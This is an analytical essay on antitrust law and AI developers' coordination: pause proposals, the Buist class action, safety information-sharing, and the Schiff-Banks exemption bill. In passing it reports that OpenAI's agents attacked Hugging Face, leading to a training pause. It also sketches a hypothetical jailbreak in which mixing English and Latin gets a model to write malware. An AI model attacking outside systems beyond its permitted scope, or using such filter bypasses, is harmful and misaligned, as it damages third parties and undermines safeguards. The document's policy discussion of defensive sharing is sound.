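OpenAI's 2018 charter goes further than any of these frameworks. In it, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Such a promise between ordinary companies would raise serious antitrust concerns. OpenAI made it as a non-profit, before it had a product to sell. It left the details to later agreements with whichever project qualified, and any such agreement would carry much more legal risk than the charter.

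### From the June statement to the lawsuit

In a June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement, the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, wrote that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Anthropic expected to slow or pause its own development "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so" in a way that others could verify. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, described this as a leading company saying it was prepared to stop developing its most lucrative products if competitors did the same.

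Anthropic said that pausing alone would only change which company was ahead. It also listed what a credible pause would need, including a trigger, a condition for lifting it and someone to settle disputes. Felstead pointed out that such a list creates a legal difficulty, because commitments, notifications, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause more likely to hold but would also help a plaintiff prove that rivals had an agreement and what its terms were.

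In July, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to the Associated Press. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. Holland & Knight summarised its three steps:

1. Independent evaluators would work inside each company, with access like that of employees. Anthropic committed to this on its own, without waiting for the others.
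2. Developers in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits. For example, a model that could exploit software flaws at a certain rate would have to pass particular alignment tests before its developer went further. The companies might also limit computing power, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI.
3. Governments and companies would extend the coordination worldwide, including to undemocratic countries, with inspections to check compliance.

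Amodei wrote that some of the coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support, possibly including antitrust waivers.

Sam Altman of OpenAI replied the same day. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI had been discussing this in recent weeks. He also promised to bring in independent evaluators. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay too, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Two days later, Altman made his remark about not waiting for an antitrust exemption. OpenAI confirmed its safety talks with Anthropic and Google the next day.

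Four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in a federal court in northern California on 18 September. They want to represent other paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the four companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, and that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan reported that they are asking for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

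The companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's requests for comment. The early court dispute was about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had refused to let the company separate itself. SpaceXAI remains in the case, but the ruling doesn't settle whether the four companies agreed to anything.

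### The case for the subscribers

Antitrust plaintiffs can prove a conspiracy without a signed contract or a secret meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a manager of two cinema chains sent the same letter to eight film distributors, asking them to impose restrictions on competing cinemas. Each distributor could see that the others had received the letter, and all of them went along with the main demands. The Supreme Court held that this could be a conspiracy even without direct communication among the distributors, because each knew the plan required the others' cooperation and took part. A published essay that calls on an entire industry to slow down reaches at least as wide an audience as the manager's letter did.

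Publication does not protect the companies either. In a 1990 case about petrol prices, the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind the court hearing *Buist*, said the legality of an exchange should not depend on its form, even if the companies used public announcements. The court allowed claims against several oil companies to go forward partly because the companies had publicised changes to dealer prices and discounts.

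The plaintiffs also have a good explanation of why an agreement would matter. Anthropic said that slowing down alone would accomplish little, and the employees who signed the July statement described the pressure against doing so. If slowing down alone makes no commercial sense, a court may more easily infer that several companies slowed down together. The plaintiffs add that Amodei's request for a waiver shows he understood the legal risk, and that Altman's refusal to wait for one shows intent.

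Their objection is narrow. According to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), they acknowledge that AI may pose safety risks and accept that any company may slow down on its own, and that the industry may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. They object that the companies took a "shortcut" by replacing individual responsibility with collective restraint. This position fits the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the engineers who banned competitive bidding, in which the justices called the safety defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

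Anthropic linked its longer testing periods to the calls for a slower pace, which is some evidence that behaviour changed too. Outside the case, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

### The case for the companies

The companies can answer that nobody agreed to terms. Amodei did not propose a speed, a date or a limit on computing power that another company could accept. He presented coordination as a future step that needed the government's help, so the natural reading is that he was asking for permission to negotiate. Altman's only specific promise was to admit independent evaluators, which adds scrutiny without requiring OpenAI to produce less. Holland & Knight noted that admitting evaluators does not require competitors to coordinate.

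In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must plead facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and that similar behaviour alone isn't enough. The plaintiffs had also quoted the head of one regional phone company, who publicly suggested that entering another's territory might bring quick money but wouldn't be right. The Court did not think this remark showed a conspiracy. More recently, a federal judge in Washington dismissed two publishers' claims against Google, commenting that "an expectation is not an agreement", according to The Business Times' *Google wins dismissal of Chegg, Penske Media lawsuits over AI overviews*. Anthropic's June statement was likewise about what it *expected* to do. But the comparison helps the companies only a little, because the publishers were describing their own dealings with Google, not a proposal from one rival to another.

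OpenAI also had its own reasons to slow down. It paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, weeks before Amodei published his essay. Losing control of its models was probably reason enough to be careful, even without a rival's promise.

The releases that followed are evidence against an agreement already being in force. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and the next version of its top model in November. This doesn't disprove an agreement, since the company had probably finished most of the work on Opus 5.5 before 12 September, and the plaintiffs could say that later models will suffer. But it does make their losses harder to measure, because they would have to show that their subscriptions would have been better without the agreement. Judge Rita Lin, who sits in the same district, recently dismissed consumers' claims that Google's default search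 agreements had held back innovation, because they had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have existed.

Under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, rivals generally do not violate the Sherman Act by jointly asking the government to act, even if they would profit from the result. The July statement was largely a request to government, as was much of Amodei's essay. The doctrine does not protect a private deal that rivals carry out while they wait for the government's answer.

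On the public record, the plaintiffs have a stronger argument that Amodei made a proposal than that anyone accepted it. Amodei described limits on development that several companies might adopt together, but Altman's words can be read as either general support or a commitment. Altman also said OpenAI had discussed pacing in recent weeks, which could mean internal discussions or talks with rivals. If the judge lets the claims proceed, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents to find out, and those might include records of the companies' private safety exchanges.

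### How a system card differs from a signal

An ordinary safety disclosure differs from a proposal to rivals in that it is useful to customers or the public, mostly reports what has already happened, and doesn't depend on what competitors do next.

| Statement | Use to customers or the public | Past or future | Condition on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | High, because customers can use the model now | Mostly past | None |
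| Capability threshold in a framework | Some, because it shows when the developer may restrict a product | Future | None |
| OpenAI's clause on weaker rivals | Some, as a warning that protections could weaken | Future | If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic's clause on delay | Some, because it corrects an earlier promise | Future | If Anthropic has a significant lead |
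| Anthropic's June statement | Little to a customer choosing a product, more to governments | Future | If rivals verifiably slow down too |
| Valassis's call | Little, according to the FTC | Future | If News America stopped the price war |
| Airlines' advance fares | Little, because nobody could buy them yet | Future | In practice, if rivals matched them |

The condition on rivals matters most, because a plan that depends on what rivals do may amount to proposing a bargain. The kind of condition also matters. OpenAI's clause would lead it to release sooner if a rival cut corners, while Anthropic's June statement offered to hold back if rivals did the same. The June statement resembles the Valassis call in form, but its audience and purpose were different. Valassis had no evident reason to give analysts so much detail, whereas Anthropic was addressing a question that governments and researchers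 were already debating, and said that a pause would need outside verification.

A forward-looking statement without such a condition can still be harmless. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, rivals learned something about an unreleased product. But the announcement also warned network defenders, and OpenAI didn't ask its competitors for anything in return.

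How easily a company can take a statement back also matters. An airline could announce a future fare and withdraw it before selling any tickets at that price, so it risked almost nothing. A developer that publishes a system card has usually released the model the same day, and can't withdraw the model without some loss if its rivals respond badly.

A system card could still contain a signal to competitors. Even after a long list of test results, a developer's statement that it would hold back its next model if its competitors held back theirs would carry the same risk as it would on an earnings call. Holland & Knight similarly contrasts companies that say they will collectively slow development with companies that invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable. A developer can usually make its point without the condition, by saying which test result would make it delay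 a model and leaving its competitors to decide how they would respond to the same result.

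## What arrangements and legal changes would let rivals share the rest?

Some warnings are too dangerous to publish, however carefully a developer words them. Suppose Alder, the invented developer from the launch example, drafts this message to its rival Birch: "Our next model, due in March, scored 71 percent on our hacking test. People who mix English and Latin in a request can get it to write working malware, so we're holding it back until our filter catches them." Birch needs to know about the Latin trick to protect its customers. But the message also reveals how strong the model is, when Alder meant to launch it, and that the launch will probably slip.

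Alder can reduce the antitrust risk by changing when it sends the message, what it includes and who receives it. For more certainty, it would need help from officials or Congress.

### What developers can do now

Alder could announce the delay publicly and then talk to Birch. OpenAI took the first step in August 2026, when it publicly warned that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. After such an announcement, engineers at the two companies can compare testing methods without telling Birch anything new about the launch. This takes little time, but Alder has to admit to customers and investors that its model is late, and it still can't publish the Latin trick until it has a fix. The engineers also need an agenda, because a follow-up question can easily take them beyond what Alder announced.

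Companies can wait to share lessons, but not urgent warnings. If Alder describes the flaw after the launch, the date is no longer a secret and Birch can still check its next model. But criminals may already have found the flaw in Birch's current one. Even the three-month delay in the old health-care guidance would be long in this industry. Anthropic announced the successor to Fable 5.1 less than ten weeks after Fable 5.1 was released.

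Combining several companies' data hides who reported what, but it also removes most of the detail engineers need. If six developers learn only that they found a combined 120 new jailbreaks last quarter, they can judge whether attacks are increasing, but they can't block any of those jailbreaks. A total can also reveal one company's data. If Birch knows that only Alder has a model in testing, the total for unreleased models is Alder's figure.

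Comparing hashed prompts avoids some of this loss, but ordinary hashing catches only exact copies of an attack, because changing one letter of a prompt changes its whole hash.

An intermediary could preserve more detail. Alder would send the full message to a trusted organisation, which would test the trick, delete the score and the dates, and pass on the rest without naming Alder. The US government's Gold Eagle clearinghouse does something similar for software flaws that AI systems discover. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the clearinghouse checks reports, removes duplicates and passes confirmed flaws to the companies that have to fix them. Taking part is voluntary.

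American airlines also use an intermediary, sending flight data and pilots' safety reports to MITRE, a non-profit that pools them so that each airline can compare itself with the rest. Chris Lehane of OpenAI cited the airline industry as a precedent for working together on safety, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. But dozens of airlines take part, so a pooled figure reveals much less about any one of them than it would about one of six AI developers.

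Intermediaries take time to check reports, and through one, Birch can't ask the engineer who found the flaw what else she tried. Using an intermediary doesn't by itself make an exchange lawful. In the Atlantic City case, a software company allegedly used hotels' confidential data to recommend room rates to their competitors. An intermediary for safety information should remove anything a competitor could use commercially.

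Companies can also limit who receives the information. In merger negotiations, they often let only a "clean team", which excludes anyone who sets prices or plans products, see the other side's confidential data. Birch could similarly let only its security staff see the messages. This wouldn't slow the messages, but repairs might take longer because the engineers who know how to retrain Birch's model are probably also building the next one. Small developers may have nobody to spare for a separate team.

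Mondaq also advises companies to consider how an exchange affects the companies it leaves out. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't include SpaceXAI or any start-ups, so they may hear about a new attack later than the largest developers do.

The easiest safeguard is to rewrite the message. Alder could instead write, "Requests that mix English and Latin can get past malware filters. Forty examples are attached." Birch's security team would know what to test and learn nothing about Alder's plans. A standard form with no space for model names, scores or dates would make this routine. A log of all messages would let a lawyer look for patterns like the evaluation notices that revealed Alder's launch date. Birch should then decide for itself how to respond, because a joint decision to delay a product or ban a customer would need a separate legal defence.

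The short version does leave out how strong Alder's model is. If the trick is dangerous only in a model that strong, Birch can't tell how urgent the warning is.

### Asking the Justice Department first

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. In their Just Security article on antitrust and AI security, Schnabel and Crane object that these procedures often take months.

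That is far too slow for an urgent warning, but developers wouldn't have to ask about each one. They could submit the rules of a standing exchange once, including the form, the log and the list of recipients, and then send warnings under those rules. In 2000 the department said it would not challenge a similar plan, proposed by the Electric Power Research Institute, for energy companies to exchange information about cybersecurity. In October 2014 it gave the same answer about a platform on which companies could report cyberattacks anonymously. It has also offered faster reviews. During the 2020 pandemic, the department and the FTC promised to answer requests about public health projects within seven days of receiving the information they needed.

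The department publishes both the request and its answer, so the public would learn the rules of the exchange even though the messages stayed private. The answer describes only the department's present intentions. A state attorney general or a customer could still sue, although a judge may find the answer persuasive.

Companies that set up a joint research project can also notify both agencies under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Courts then judge the project under the rule of reason, and a successful plaintiff can generally recover only its actual losses instead of three times as much. Holland & Knight describes the protection in this and similar laws as partial. Schnabel and Crane think this protection will seldom be available for AI security, because urgent technical work rarely begins with a formal contract.

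### The cybersecurity precedent

Companies had the same worry about sharing warnings of hackers with competitors, and lawyers had been telling them that doing so might raise antitrust concerns. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC responded with a joint policy statement. They wrote that antitrust was not "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing", since such information is usually technical.

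Congress went further 20 months later with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the Act, private companies don't violate antitrust law when they exchange threat indicators or defensive measures, or help one another deal with a threat, for cybersecurity purposes. This protects them from private lawsuits as well as agency enforcement. But the Act doesn't permit price-fixing, market division, monopolisation or boycotts. It also doesn't permit exchanges of price or cost information, "customer lists, or information regarding future competitive planning".

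The Act covers only part of what AI developers want to share. It would clearly cover details of a spy group's malware, or evidence that hackers were trying to steal a model's weights. It less clearly covers a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain nerve agents, because nobody has attacked a computer system in the usual sense. Coverage of distillation is also doubtful. The Act excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service, and a company accused of copying Claude could argue that it did nothing else. Anthropic could respond that opening thousands of fraudulent accounts goes beyond a terms-of-service violation.

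The Act expired on 30 September 2025 and lapsed for about six weeks before Congress revived it for short periods. It now runs until 11 December 2026. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that the House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that on 1 November, 35 business associations, representing banks and utilities among others, asked congressional leaders to keep that provision in the final bill. If the Act lapses again, exchanges made while it was in force will stay protected, but new ones will depend on the 2014 statement and ordinary antitrust law.

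### The Schiff-Banks bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a similar exemption for AI on 23 July 2026, with Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides sponsoring it in the House. The text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* borrows from the 2015 law but differs from it in several important ways:

| | 2014 statement | 2015 Act | Schiff-Banks bill |
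|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Technical information about cyber threats | Threat indicators, defensive measures and related help | Information and help relating to six AI risks, and joint delays |
| Commercial information it excludes by name | Prices, output, business plans | Prices, costs, customer lists, future competitive planning | Prices and costs |
| Protection from private suits | None | Yes | Yes, if the company proves its good faith and purpose |
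| Status in early December 2026 | Still in effect | Due to expire on 11 December | Not enacted |

The six covered risks are the potential for AI to:

- fall into the hands of China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or a company that one of them owns, controls or directs, through theft or distillation for example, in a way that significantly threatens national security;
- substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
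- disrupt critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security or public health;
- substantially reduce people's ability to monitor, contain or shut it down;
- improve itself, or help other AI improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the harms above;
- be open to unauthorised access, including distillation, that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

Alder's Latin trick would almost certainly qualify, since it helps people write malware. The fake dating profiles in Anthropic's September report probably wouldn't, and neither would most propaganda. The case of the Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of distillation is less clear. Alibaba is a private business, so a developer relying on the first risk might have to show that the Chinese government controls or directs it. Otherwise, the developer would have to show that the copying created a substantial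 risk of another listed harm.

The companies must act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, though the bill allows an "insubstantial part" of the action to have other purposes. Alder's original message might therefore qualify even though it includes a launch date. Alder could also argue that the whole message was about safety, because the date showed how much time Birch had to prepare.

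A company that receives information has two further duties, to use it for a security purpose and to have reasonable internal controls that limit other uses. If Birch used Alder's warning to time a discount, Birch would lose its protection. Alder would apparently keep its own, provided that it had sent the warning in good faith. Outsiders would struggle to show why Birch chose a particular week for its discount, but the bill would place the burden of proof on Birch.

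The bill makes the exemption an affirmative defence, so a company that claims it has to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and with the required exclusive purpose. This protects customers against excuses made up later. It also makes the exemption less reassuring, because a company may have to hand over internal documents and spend years in court before it can use its defence. By contrast, courts must promptly dismiss suits over sharing that complies with the 2015 Act.

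The bill's list of exclusions is shorter too. The protection for exchanging information doesn't extend to price-fixing, market division, monopolisation, boycotts or "exchanges of price or cost information". The list matches the 2015 Act's word for word, except that it omits customer lists and future competitive planning. The bill therefore doesn't exclude launch dates or the capabilities of unreleased models, which lawyers consider among the most sensitive things developers could share.

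The omission may be deliberate. A warning about an unreleased model almost always reveals something about future products, so the longer list could have ruled out the exchanges that matter most for safety. But the drafters could have allowed companies to share test results and still excluded release dates, which a rival's security team usually doesn't need.

The bill also treats public and secret information alike. A developer doesn't have to publish anything before or after an exchange, and the exemption doesn't depend on how old or specific the information is. Courts use those factors to judge how much an exchange could harm competition, while the exemption depends mainly on why the companies made the exchange. The two tests can therefore give different results. For example, Alder gave notice in good faith, for safety reasons, that final evaluations had begun, but the notice still let Birch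 shorten a discount at customers' expense.

### Agreements to delay

A separate part of the bill would let rivals agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI if their exclusive purpose is to reduce covered risks. They must first send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the scope of the restriction, but they don't have to wait for an answer and could stop work the same day. The bill's exclusions, such as the one for price-fixing, apply only to exchanges of information, so whether it protects an agreement to delay would depend almost entirely on the companies' purpose.

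The department would have to keep the notices secret and could use them only to decide whether to seek an injunction. Customers might therefore wait months for a better model without learning that its developer had agreed with a rival to hold it back. Publishing each notice after the delay ended would reduce this problem without warning an attacker too early.

A one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, overstates this safeguard by saying that companies must notify the department before "any coordinated action". The bill requires notice only before a joint delay or restriction, and lets companies exchange information without telling anyone.

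The department could ask a court to stop an arrangement that would otherwise violate antitrust law. It would win if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if their arrangement was likely to increase the covered risks overall. Higher prices or slower innovation alone would not be enough. Latta's earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would have given enforcers much more power. The FTC would also have received the notices, and either agency could have ended the protection by determining that companies were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". That would have protected competition better, but companies could not have been sure that their exemption would last.

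Neither version would affect EU law. A developer with European customers would still have to comply with Article 101, which a single exchange about future plans can infringe.

### What happened in the defence bill

Latta offered his version in June as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill, which Congress passes nearly every year. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the defence legislation earlier in the year. The exemption was not final, because the Senate had not begun to debate its bill. A vote to start debate failed 50 to 46 in July, after Democrats objected to military action involving Iran and to the overall level of funding.

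Lau and colleagues reported that, as of 1 December, lawmakers were still trying to add limits on chip exports to the final defence bill. No exemption for AI companies had become law, and it was unclear whether the final text would include one. If it doesn't, the sponsors will have to start again in January, when Democrats will control both houses. That may help Schiff and Whitesides. Whitesides co-chairs a new House group on AI safety and innovation.

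### New guidance from the agencies

The agencies can explain how they would treat safety exchanges without an act of Congress. In 2026 they asked the public what should replace the collaboration guidelines they had withdrawn. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in March that businesses needed "clear, stable guidance" (Eichelberger, 2026, *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says*). In April he said his team was thinking about how to support a strong American AI industry while keeping companies from colluding (Semafor, 2026, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*).

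According to Schnabel and Crane, those who replied asking for guidance on AI security included the research organisation RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and Alden Abbott of the Mercatus Center, a former general counsel of the FTC. Some of these groups usually oppose regulation, so the request has support well beyond the AI companies. However, it came partly from interested parties, since Schnabel and Crane's own Law Reform Institute also replied.

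The agencies had issued nothing on AI security by August. On 17 September, Stanley Woodward, who had taken over the antitrust division, said the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 statement to cover AI. Two months later, most of the antitrust experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance or quicker review letters. One preferred guidance because agencies can easily change or withdraw it as the technology develops. Developers might see that as a weakness, since the agencies withdrew the previous guidelines in December 2024, but a statute can also lapse, as the 2015 Act did for six weeks.

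### Do developers need an exemption?

Schnabel and Crane argue that legal uncertainty alone is enough to stop useful work. A researcher who discovers a flaw may need to contact a rival the same day, but company lawyers don't find the law clear enough to let researchers do this on their own. Busy researchers then don't bother to ask for permission, and start-ups with few lawyers are even less likely to try. Felstead's guess about why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models is consistent with this argument.

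The evidence for this comes mostly from the companies and from off-the-record remarks by their employees. Schnabel and Crane accept that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation, and a lawyer's warning gives a company a convenient reason not to help a competitor.

Antitrust officials past and present have been sceptical of an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, said there was "no AI exemption from laws already on the books". Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division in the same years, said companies didn't need an exemption to cooperate legitimately on safety and security, because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. Some smaller technology companies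 also worry that an exemption would entrench the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

Others think existing law already allows plenty of cooperation. Lehane said OpenAI's talks with Anthropic and Google needed no waiver. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, wrote in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies could do more together than the debate suggested, through several existing routes with different degrees of protection. Even Hanley and Rao, who called the request for an exemption a ruse, proposed a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. The companies disagree. Google supports the Schiff-Banks bill, and Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver.

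The two sides disagree less about sharing information than they seem to. Schnabel and Crane accept that existing law presumably allows some sharing about AI security, and that the 2015 Act may not have greatly changed what was legal. They think the Act's main benefit was legal certainty. Officials can't provide the same certainty, because they can't stop private plaintiffs from suing. Subscribers sued over an alleged slowdown six days after Amodei's essay, while officials were still discussing what the law allowed. But that suit concerns the pace of development, so an official statement about sharing jailbreaks wouldn't have prevented it.

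An updated version of the 2014 statement would probably remove most of the legal doubt about sharing threat indicators and jailbreaks. Joint delays are different because courts may treat them as restrictions on output, and agency guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs. Companies that want to agree on delays therefore have a much stronger case for legislation, but customers also have more reason to worry about what it would permit.

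The companies' requests have reflected this difference. Woodward said in September that any frontier developer with a concern could have a meeting, and that none had asked for one. Three weeks later, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.
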